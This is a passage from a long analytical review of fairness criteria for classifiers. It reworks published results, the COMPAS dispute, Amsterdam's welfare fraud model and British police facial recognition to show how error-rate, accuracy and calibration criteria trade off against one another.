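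A classifier that takes each person's group as an input can correct for the shift and keep using the second feature. When Zafar and colleagues allowed this, their constrained classifier was 80% accurate, with error-rate gaps of 1 and 2 points, which made it both fairer and more accurate than the ordinary classifier. The loss of accuracy in this dataset therefore came from withholding group membership, and equalizing error rates did not by itself reduce accuracy.

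### Gaps in the same direction

In another dataset, one group was harder to classify and had more errors of both kinds. The gaps below are the first group's rate minus the second's, in percentage points.

| Constraint | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 25 | 14 |
| Equal false positive rates | 77% | 0 | 19 |
| Equal false negative rates | 77% | 55 | 4 |
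| Both | 69% | −1 | 6 |

Closing one gap in error rates between the groups widened the other. Closing both lowered overall accuracy by 11 points. The published rates show that accuracy fell from about 71% to 68% for the group the ordinary classifier served worse, and from about 90% to 70% for the other group.

When Zafar and colleagues repeated this test in 2019, accuracy fell even further, from 81% to 58%. The classifier came close to equal error rates by predicting a positive outcome for about 90% of each group, with false positive rates of 80% and 85%. The correction they made to their constraint that year can't explain the change, because it makes no difference when base rates are equal. The results may differ because the solver can stop at different solutions.

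A constraint can narrow the gap between two groups' error rates with only a modest loss of accuracy, yet make some of those rates worse. In the 2019 version of a third dataset, the ordinary classifier had false positive rates of 25% and 4%, and a false negative rate of 15% in both groups. A constraint on false positives changed the false positive rates to 15% and 10%, and accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. The false negative rates rose to 24% and 25%, though the gap between them stayed close to zero.

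### Defendants in Florida

The first test on real data used records of defendants whom officials in Broward County, Florida, screened with the COMPAS tool in 2013 and 2014. Zafar and colleagues used age, gender, race, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge to predict which of the 5,278 Black and white defendants would reoffend within two years. They split the data at random five times, training on 50% each time, and averaged the results. When they repeated the test in 2019, they trained on 70%.

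They compared their constraint with Hardt and colleagues' adjustment after training and with a simple method of their own, which retrains the classifier with ever larger penalties for mistakes about the group with the higher error rate. The table gives each method's results when the goal was to equalise both error rates. The gaps are the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points, with the false positive gap first.

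| | Accuracy, 2017 | Gaps, 2017 | Accuracy, 2019 | Gaps, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18, −30 | 66.4% | 18, −29 |
| Covariance constraint | 66.1% | 3, −11 | 65.4% | −2, −3 |
| Larger penalties | 66.0% | 1, −9 | 61.5% | −19, 13 |
| Hardt and colleagues | 64.5% | −1, −1 | 63.2% | 2, 1 |

In the 2017 experiment, each split left 2,639 people for testing. The constraint added about 18 mistakes to the ordinary classifier's total, and Hardt and colleagues' method added about 61. The constraint added fewer mistakes partly because it equalized error rates less fully, leaving an 11-point gap in false negatives.

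The simple penalty method did as well as the constraint in 2017, but in 2019 it overshot and reversed both gaps. The constraint got closer to equal rates in 2019 than in 2017. It had more training data and a corrected formula by then, and the two papers don't show which of these helped.

Every method in this test could use race when making decisions, so the results don't show how well the constraint works when race is withheld.

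### The constraint nobody tested

Zafar and colleagues report accuracy for everyone together, but their other figures are enough to work it out for each group. The ordinary classifier's false negative rate was 31% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants, and its false positive rate was 35% and 17%. Of the Black defendants, 52.3% reoffended, so the error rate for them was

0.523 × 0.31 + 0.477 × 0.35 = 0.329

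The same calculation for white defendants, of whom 39.1% reoffended, gives an error rate of 0.342. The unconstrained classifier was therefore about 67% accurate for Black defendants and 66% accurate for white defendants. It already almost satisfied an equal-accuracy constraint, even though Black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely to get a high-risk prediction as white defendants who did not.

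Both papers define a constraint for equal accuracy, but neither reports a test of it. Their experiments constrain only selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates.

The 2019 paper did include data with a large accuracy gap. Zafar and colleagues used records of 84,868 people whom New York police stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The positive outcome was having no weapon. A classifier could be 97% accurate by predicting this for everyone, so the researchers cut the data to 5,832 people, half of them armed.

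On this smaller dataset, the ordinary classifier was 75.1% accurate. Its false positive rates were 38% for Black pedestrians and 11% for white pedestrians, and its false negative rates were 19% and 31%, respectively. The same calculation as before gives accuracies of 73% for Black pedestrians and 86% for white pedestrians.

That gap depends on how the researchers reduced the dataset. In the original data on police stops, 97% of Black pedestrians and 85% of white pedestrians had no weapon. In the smaller dataset, 57% and 17% had none. If the classifier kept the same false positive and false negative rates on the original data, it would be about 80% accurate for Black pedestrians and 72% accurate for white ones. White pedestrians, rather than Black pedestrians, would then get the less accurate predictions, even though the classifier had not changed. Equal accuracy is therefore hard to judge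 on data that researchers have rebalanced.

In the stop-and-frisk test, withholding race lowered the classifier's accuracy from 72.6% to 64.2% when both error rates were constrained. The remaining gaps in error rates were similar, at 7 points each with race and 4 to 5 points without it. Hardt and colleagues' method, which needs race, reached 72.2% accuracy with gaps of 2 and 6 points. The simple penalty method reached only 43.5%, with a 95-point gap in false negatives.

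### Closing an accuracy gap

Zhao and colleagues tested equal accuracy directly, together with equalised odds. They trained a neural network to convert each person's features into a new set of numbers, which the classifier used to make its prediction. They trained two more networks to predict each person's group from those numbers, one for people with a positive outcome and the other for people with a negative one. Training penalised the first network when these group predictions were accurate. It also gave the false positive and false negative rates equal weight, regardless of how many people had each outcome.

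On the Adult dataset, the base rate of high earnings was 31% for men and 11% for women. The method proposed in the paper nearly eliminated the accuracy gap at its strictest setting. All the other methods tested had an accuracy gap of around 12 points, including two that had made the equalised-odds gap small.

The identity for the accuracy gap under equalised odds explains how this can happen. If the groups' base rates differ by 20 points and their accuracies by 12, the false negative rate and the false positive rate must be about 60 points apart. Classifiers trained for accuracy on this dataset tend to miss many high earners and wrongly flag few low earners, because low earners make up three-quarters of the data.

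Closing the accuracy gap means bringing the false positive and false negative rates together. This adds errors overall here, because each point added to the false positive rate creates about three times as many mistakes as a point off the false negative rate removes. As expected, the method of Zhao and colleagues made noticeably more total errors on Adult than the alternatives.

On COMPAS, where 47% of defendants reoffended, their method reduced both the accuracy gap and the equalised-odds gap, and lost less accuracy than the other fairness methods. But COMPAS is a weak test of equal accuracy, since even an ordinary classifier nearly satisfies it.

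Constraints aimed at other criteria can widen an accuracy gap. Khatti and colleagues trained neural networks on the Adult dataset with a constraint on the ratio of selection rates, one they call "equal impact", or both. The last row of the table, calculated from the counts they publish, is for a rule that predicts low earnings for everyone.

| | Overall accuracy | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates only | 81.4% | 76.4% | 91.5% |
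| Equal impact only | 84.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% |
| Both constraints | 75.7% | 69.3% | 88.8% |
| "Nobody is a high earner" | 75.6% | 69.1% | 88.8% |

With both constraints, the model's accuracy fell to 76%, which Khatti and colleagues describe as a larger reduction than either constraint causes alone. The drop is much more severe than it sounds, because a rule that ignores every feature is almost as accurate. The accuracy gap between men and women was also wider than with either constraint alone, at almost 20 points.

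On the law student data, their constrained models were all about 90% accurate, but predicting a positive outcome for everyone would have been right 89% of the time. The constraints also require more computing. On a laptop, training a model on Adult took an average of about two and a half hours with the covariance constraint and more than six hours with their most accurate proxy.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggested a way to close accuracy gaps without a constraint. They divide the difference between groups' error rates into parts due to small samples, overly simple models and outcomes that the features can't predict. Adding people to the training data reduces the first part, while reducing the last requires better features. In tests on income, hospital deaths and book reviews, they found that collecting data could often reduce a gap without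 lowering accuracy. This approach suits the case where one group is harder to classify, which is where constraints did the most damage in the invented data. It doesn't help a lender that can't get more data, or whose features are already as informative as they can be.

### Which method costs least

Friedler and colleagues published an early independent comparison of variations of four methods in 2019. Islam and colleagues later tested 18 variants of 13 methods, including those of Zafar and colleagues, on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. Each method improved the criterion it was designed to improve, but its effect on other criteria was unpredictable.

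The amount of accuracy lost depended on how badly an ordinary classifier violated the fairness criterion. On the Adult dataset, an ordinary logistic regression came close to equalised odds but was far from demographic parity. Methods that aimed for demographic parity lost much more accuracy than most of those that aimed for equal error rates.

Zafar and colleagues found the same pattern for selection rates in synthetic data. They made two datasets that differed only in how strongly group membership was related to the outcome, and an ordinary classifier was 87% accurate on both. In the first, it selected 33% of one group and 74% of the other, and making the rates nearly equal lowered accuracy to 74%. In the second, it selected 21% and 87%, and making the rates nearly equal lowered accuracy to 60%.

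Islam and colleagues also found that methods applied after training were 2% to 5% less accurate, on average, than other methods aiming for the same criterion. The researchers attribute this to the limited information these methods use. The methods were also more likely to change a person's prediction when only the person's sex or race changed. But they were generally the fastest, and their results didn't depend on the type of model they adjusted.

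André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, a co-inventor of the original adjustment method, came to the opposite conclusion in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). After thousands of model evaluations, they found that simple adjustment after training matched or beat the other methods they could test. They argue that earlier comparisons were misleading because some methods started from a better model than others, and some enforced the criterion less strictly.

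The 2017 COMPAS results illustrate the second problem. Hardt and colleagues' method was 1.6 points less accurate than the covariance constraint, but it reduced both gaps to 1 point, while the constraint left gaps of 3 and 11 points. A fair comparison would loosen Hardt and colleagues' method or tighten the constraint until both left gaps of the same size. In the stop-and-frisk results, where the two methods left more similar gaps, they were almost equally accurate.

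Cruz and Hardt's result is the better guide for organisations that can use group membership when making decisions, but it doesn't settle the question for those that can't.

### Group-specific thresholds in 2026

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group-specific thresholds with the Fairlearn package on eight tasks. The models were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, the last two of which combine many decision trees. The table shows the equalised-odds gap for gradient boosting, in percentage points. This gap compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so one badly served group is enough to make it large.

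| Task | Groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 52.8 | 0.7 |
| Maths results | Sex | 31.4 | 11.4 |
| Income, recent census surveys | Race | 76.7 | 41.7 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 100.0 | 65.9 |
| Use of health care | Race | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Default on personal loans | Income | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Default on farm business loans | Business type | 7.3 | 17.7 |

The eighth task uses the bar exam data again with slightly different preparation, and the gap fell from 51.8 points to 1.6.

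Across all the models, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 12 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but in only 3 of the 7 cases where it started below 10. On an additional credit card dataset, all three models started with gaps below 2 points and ended with larger ones. A gap near zero has little room to shrink, and thresholds that fit chance patterns in one sample may not suit the next. Narla advises developers to measure the gap before trying to fix it.

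The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. They come from thresholds that equalise selection rates, and Narla also switched the goal from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative outcomes equal total weight. Together, these changes lowered the accuracy of gradient boosting on the bar exam data by 15.9 points and that of the random forest by 1 point, although both models nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates. Without a test that changed only the goal, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the fairness constraint.

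A similar problem affects the personal loans. Before the change, gradient boosting predicted default almost three times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards, the rates were nearly equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. Many more poor borrowers would have been turned down, even though the ratio alone would make the change look like a success for them.

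### How much a few points mean

The COMPAS gap of 100 points in the table above is largely due to tiny groups. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. An error rate based on one person can only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the original gap was 29.6 points.

Chance matters for larger groups too. Zafar and colleagues tested on half of the COMPAS data, which included about 410 white and 830 Black defendants who had reoffended. With false negative rates near 50%, the difference between the two groups' rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a measured gap of 3 or even 5 points could easily appear when the true gap is zero. Averaging over five splits reduces this error less than averaging over five independent samples would, because all five splits reuse the same 5,278 people. Neither paper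 gives a margin of error for its main results.

Researchers disagree about how much results depend on the way the data is divided into training and test sets. Friedler and colleagues found that results were sensitive to this split, as Narla notes, while Islam and colleagues found that most methods were stable. But a method that is stable on average can still give an unlucky developer a poor result, and most developers train the final classifier only once.

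The choice of data for setting thresholds can matter as much as the split. Fairlearn's documented examples set thresholds on the model's training records. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. In the maths data, thresholds set this way raised the random forest's gap in selection rates from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla set them on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

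### What the benchmark datasets leave out

Studies that use the same dataset don't always include the same people. For COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues kept 5,278 Black and white defendants, while Islam and colleagues used 7,214 people and compared Black defendants with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues describe their two groups as Black and white, but their "white" group appears to include everyone who isn't Black, because it contains about 3,000 of their 6,172 people, while the dataset of Zafar and colleagues has only 2,103 white defendants. Small differences between their results may be due as much to who was in the data as to the method.

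The datasets are also old. Adult comes from the 1994 American census, and its income cut-off of $50,000 would be more than $100,000 in today's money. The law school data comes from a study published in 1998. Narla replaced Adult with recent census surveys, partly because Ding and colleagues had criticised Adult in 2021.

Newer data wouldn't fix every problem with the Adult dataset, because its label doesn't correspond to any real decision. No lender or employer needs to predict whether someone already earns more than $50,000. A false negative on this task harms nobody, so researchers can use it to count errors but not to measure the harm errors would do in a real decision.

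When the data comes from real decisions, those decisions affect what it contains. The New York records cover only people whom police chose to stop, a problem known as selective labels. COMPAS labels depend on who comes to the attention of the police, and Islam and colleagues point out that police watch some communities more closely than others. If officers miss more crimes by white defendants, some of the classifier's apparent false positives for that group are correct predictions.

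## What systems in use have shown

The COMPAS records that researchers use as a benchmark come from a dispute over how the tool treated real defendants. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. COMPAS gave each person a score from 1 to 10, based largely on a questionnaire, and labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

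### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers only people scored before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release. The reporters looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated a medium or high score as a positive prediction, meaning a prediction that the person would be arrested again.

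The final sample of 7,214 people included 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Medium or high score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, no new arrest | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, new arrest | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, no new arrest | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

ProPublica's main finding was that false positive and false negative rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

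The reporters also compared Black and white defendants of the same age and gender, with similar criminal histories and the same later outcome. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Because this comparison holds the later outcome fixed, it is closer to a test of equalised odds than of calibration.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, responded with a 37-page critique. It focused on how often each label turned out to be wrong, as Barenstein explains in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). It also objected that ProPublica had not reported accuracy by race, which was similar for the two groups. ProPublica's counts are enough to calculate the rates that each side relied on:

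| Rate | Black | White | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | ProPublica |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | ProPublica |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% | Northpointe |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% | Northpointe |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | Northpointe |

Both sides' figures are right. By Chouldechova's identity, similar false discovery rates go with very different false positive rates at these base rates (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones). Accuracy was similar for the two groups because COMPAS made more false positives about Black defendants and more false negatives about white ones, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

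ProPublica's article blurred the distinction between accuracy and precision by stating that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" for 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants. Those figures are the shares of medium and high scores that were correct. Accuracy, which also counts low scores, was higher for white defendants.

In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters went further and argued that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own counts show the opposite. The argument used the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But this ratio measures how much a medium or high score raises the odds of a new arrest, and Black defendants started from higher odds:

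- Black defendants: 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, or 63%
- White defendants: 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, or 59%

ProPublica's counts for the separate COMPAS score for violent crime give an accuracy of 62% for Black defendants and 78% for white ones, so Northpointe's defence on accuracy doesn't extend to that score. Few people in either group had a new arrest for violence, so accuracy depended mostly on false positives, which were twice as common among Black defendants (38% against 18%). If the score had flagged nobody, it would have been correct for 86% of Black defendants and 91% of white ones.

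The scores were similarly reliable across racial groups, but not for men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high score for general reoffending were arrested again within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### The criminologists' rejoinder

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. They objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism score for people on probation or parole, and had never intended its three risk levels to be yes-or-no predictions. They added that a difference in average scores is not in itself evidence of bias.

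Their own test follows the standards for educational and psychological tests. It asks whether a given score predicts the same arrest rate for both races, as Cleary's 1966 definition did for college grades. Using ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, they found these arrest rates:

| COMPAS label | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

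The score also ranked defendants about equally well within each race, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Black and 0.69 for white defendants. After accounting for score, age and gender, Flores and colleagues found no statistically significant racial difference in the chance of a new arrest.

The six-point gap among people with low scores is probably not due to chance, since it is more than three times its standard error in ProPublica's slightly larger sample. But the low label covers four different scores, and Black defendants tended to have higher scores overall, so a larger share of them may have been near the top of that range. The regressions avoid this problem by using exact scores.

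The objections to ProPublica's method are weaker. Broward County used the score before trial, so an audit of its effects there had to include pretrial defendants. A judge has to release or detain someone, even though the score has ten values. The racial gap in false positives doesn't depend on grouping medium with high scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, Black defendants with no new arrest were about three times as likely as white ones to have received a high score.

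### A mistake in ProPublica's data

Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently, found an error that both sides had missed. ProPublica collected arrest records up to April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if COMPAS had scored them by April 1, 2014. It dropped people scored after that date if they had no new arrest, but kept 998 who had one. This raised the share of people with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%.

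The correction affects the two sides' evidence differently:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Medium or high scores that were right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

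Everyone Barenstein removed had a new arrest, so the false positive rates don't change and ProPublica's central finding stands. Accuracy for all defendants together changes little, as Barenstein concludes, but the racial gap in accuracy doubles, from 3.2 to 6.5 points. With fewer new arrests in the data, false positives make up more of each group's errors, and they are much more common among Black defendants. The corrected data weaken the claim that COMPAS was equally accurate for both races.

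The same mistake affects many later studies because researchers used ProPublica's files as they were. Barenstein lists Zafar and colleagues among those who used the data.

### What arrest records can't settle

Correcting the sample doesn't make arrests a reliable record of crime. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only new arrests, and ProPublica had the same limitation.

If arrests are biased, unequal treatment can look like equal error. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and police arrest all of them. Police also patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest 100 innocent people there. A classifier uses features such as address to predict arrest. In both groups it flags 80% of the people with a new arrest, innocent or not, and 10% of everyone else:

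| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 320 | 240 |
| People with no new arrest | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 70 |
| Recorded false negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded accuracy | 86% | 87% |
| Innocent people flagged | 140 of 700, or 20% | 70 of 700, or 10% |
| Actual accuracy | 80% | 87% |

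According to the records, the classifier satisfies equalised odds and nearly satisfies equal accuracy, but innocent people in group A are actually twice as likely to be flagged. The classifier's flags on 80 innocent people are recorded as correct predictions because police arrested them, so a constraint on the recorded error rates would not correct this disparity.

Selective labels can also distort comparisons between groups, even if every arrest is justified, because courts don't learn what detained people would have done if released. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 in each group would reoffend if released. In group A, judges detain 60 of the flagged people, including 40 of the 50 who would reoffend. Only 10 of the 40 they release then commit a new crime, so the flag appears to be right 25% of the time. If judges release everyone in group B, the same flag appears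 to be right 50% of the time. An auditor would see a violation of predictive parity that the judges' decisions had created.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam avoided part of this problem by having people check a model's decisions before they affected anyone. The model predicted which welfare applications needed investigation, using 15 features that didn't include gender or ethnic background. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems more often and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports analysed results that the city calculated for it from confidential data.

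The city chose to equalise what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Its aim was to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. This criterion differs from an equal false positive rate, because

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the share of the group whose applications need investigation. If p is higher in one group, equal shares mean that people in that group who have done nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged.

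The first model did not meet the city's criterion:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |

The last two rows are not in the article but follow from the other figures. As with COMPAS, accuracy is almost equal, but one group has many more false positives and the other has more false negatives. The model would have passed an equal-accuracy test with a tolerance of a few points.

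Amsterdam's model was at first almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants for investigation as Western ones. To reduce this gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications labelled as needing investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the others. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. The city reported in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

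The improvement also widened the gap in false discovery rates. Because the city had corrected only for nationality, the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew too.

From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. The gaps reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, while women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model in November.

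Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for the pilot. More than half of the training cases were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have closed the gaps between groups.

A change in base rates alone probably doesn't explain the reversal either. In the first model's results, about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigation. With those base rates, equal false positive shares require a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rates had then become equal and the error rates had stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged more often, not less. The error rates must have changed too, perhaps because different people applied, investigators judged cases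 differently or the earlier correction fitted chance patterns in old data.

Benchmark experiments had already shown that a fairness constraint can miss its target on new data or overshoot it, as Zafar and colleagues' penalty method did on COMPAS. Amsterdam's pilot adds evidence that this can happen even after a careful developer has tested a correction and found that it works. The pilot also shows why a model needs to be compared with the process it replaces. Caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Because the model completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, the city could no longer tell whether the model was fairer.

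Reducing one kind of bias doesn't necessarily increase another when base rates differ, although Lighthouse Reports concludes that it "always" will. The theorems don't support that conclusion, and Amsterdam's figures provide a counterexample. A perfect model would have eliminated the gaps in false positive and false discovery rates and reduced the gap in the share of people flagged from 18 points to 13, the difference in base rates. Amsterdam faced a trade-off because its correction didn't make the model much better at telling applications apart.

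### Face searches by British police

British police instead bought a more accurate facial recognition system. Officers use it to search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs, usually to identify someone in an image from a security camera or phone. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full test results.

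The test measured two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that find the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match, so it is like an ordinary false positive rate.

At the setting police use, the facial recognition system found the right person in more than 99% of searches where a correct match existed. But the Home Office acknowledged that, in limited circumstances, the system was more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that at a lower setting, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

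Equal accuracy would be a poor test for this difference. Suppose the system finds 99% of true matches in every group at the lower setting, and half of all searches are for people in the database. Accuracy would be 99.5% for white people and 96.8% for Black people, even though false matches were more than 100 times as common for Black people. The system would pass with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Bell and colleagues pointed out this weakness of fixed tolerances when error rates are low.

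The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, made by Idemia. In tests, it found every true match and returned no false ones for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This agrees with the proofs, which allow all the error criteria to hold at once when prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction is more realistic for face matching than for predicting crime, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and testers can know which.

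A system that produces no false matches in testing may still produce some in use. If testers ran 1,000 searches for people in one group who weren't in the database and got no false matches, the true rate for that group could still be about 0.3%. Amsterdam's experience is another reason to measure the gaps between groups again after deployment. The Home Office planned an operational test of the new algorithm for early 2026.

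The Home Office also points out that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually check every possible match before police act on it. These checks should reduce the harm from false matches, but its summary gives no figures on how often they catch one or whether they work equally well for every group. The department asked the police inspectorate to carry out an inspection.

The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the old system's bias only about a week before it responded publicly in December 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), since the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

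## Surveys and arguments about which criterion matters

The theorems force a choice between criteria but give no reason to prefer one to another. ProPublica and Northpointe used much the same records but disagreed because each thought a different error rate mattered. Philosophers and statisticians have since argued about which criteria a fair classifier must meet, and survey researchers have asked the public the same question.

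### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a decision maker who holds everyone to the same standard will usually have unequal error rates. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone above 50%. Two groups have 100 applicants each:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
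| 20% | 10 people | 40 people |
| 40% | 20 people | 30 people |
| 60% | 30 people | 20 people |
| 80% | 40 people | 10 people |

The single threshold gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants rejected | 10 of 60, or 17% | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Bad applicants approved | 20 of 40, or 50% | 10 of 60, or 17% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Good applicants in group B are three times as likely to be turned away as those in group A, although the lender used the same rule for everyone. Accuracy is equal only because the two groups' distributions are mirror images. The lender could cut group B's false negative rate to 20% by also approving group B applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, but it would then be rejecting people in group A with the same chance of repaying.

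Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. If a lender held group B to a higher standard than group A, the marginal applicant it approved in B, meaning the least promising one, would be more promising than the marginal applicant it approved in A. Error rates also count everyone far from the margin, so they depend on how many such people each group has.

Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no optimal policy satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. A tiny change in the distributions would remove the exceptions. But the theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't rule out optimal policies with gaps small enough for an auditor to ignore.

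Their medical example shows how equalising rates can hurt both groups. They estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to use a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would have a test that wasn't worthwhile.

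The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* applies the argument to violent reoffending in the COMPAS data. If judges should detain anyone with a risk of at least 25%, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures swapped, which would widen the gap in false positive rates.) The lower threshold would be too strict for white defendants, and the higher one would lead to more violent crime in Black communities, if most such crime happens within communities.

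Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute Hardt and colleagues' claim that equal error rates reward better data. Their model ranked Black defendants by risk slightly better than white ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.75, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Discarding information about Black defendants lowered that rate, but it matched the white rate only when the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. This is a good objection to equalising false positive rates alone, but a weaker one to equalised odds, because a model that ranks one group so much less accurately would probably miss more of that group's reoffenders at the same false positive rate.

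The single-threshold argument assumes that the scores reflect what the lender could know about each person. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could base its scores on postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank could still turn away creditworthy Black applicants because their neighbours default, which resembles the illegal practice of redlining. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that different thresholds may be justified if detention does more damage to one group, or if lending standards affect the long-run distribution of wealth. Unequal error rates don't prove bias, but an auditor who finds them still has to check what went into the scores.

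*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how group fairness constraints affect inframarginality. With Celis and colleagues' algorithm, giving more weight to a group constraint increased inframarginality. The paper also acknowledges that reducing inframarginality can leave groups unequal.

### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden uses a thought experiment to try to separate the statistical question from disputes about real data. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then assigned at random to room A or room B. A predictor uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could predict better.

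Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels predict, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people, 9 get heads | 10 people, 6 get heads |
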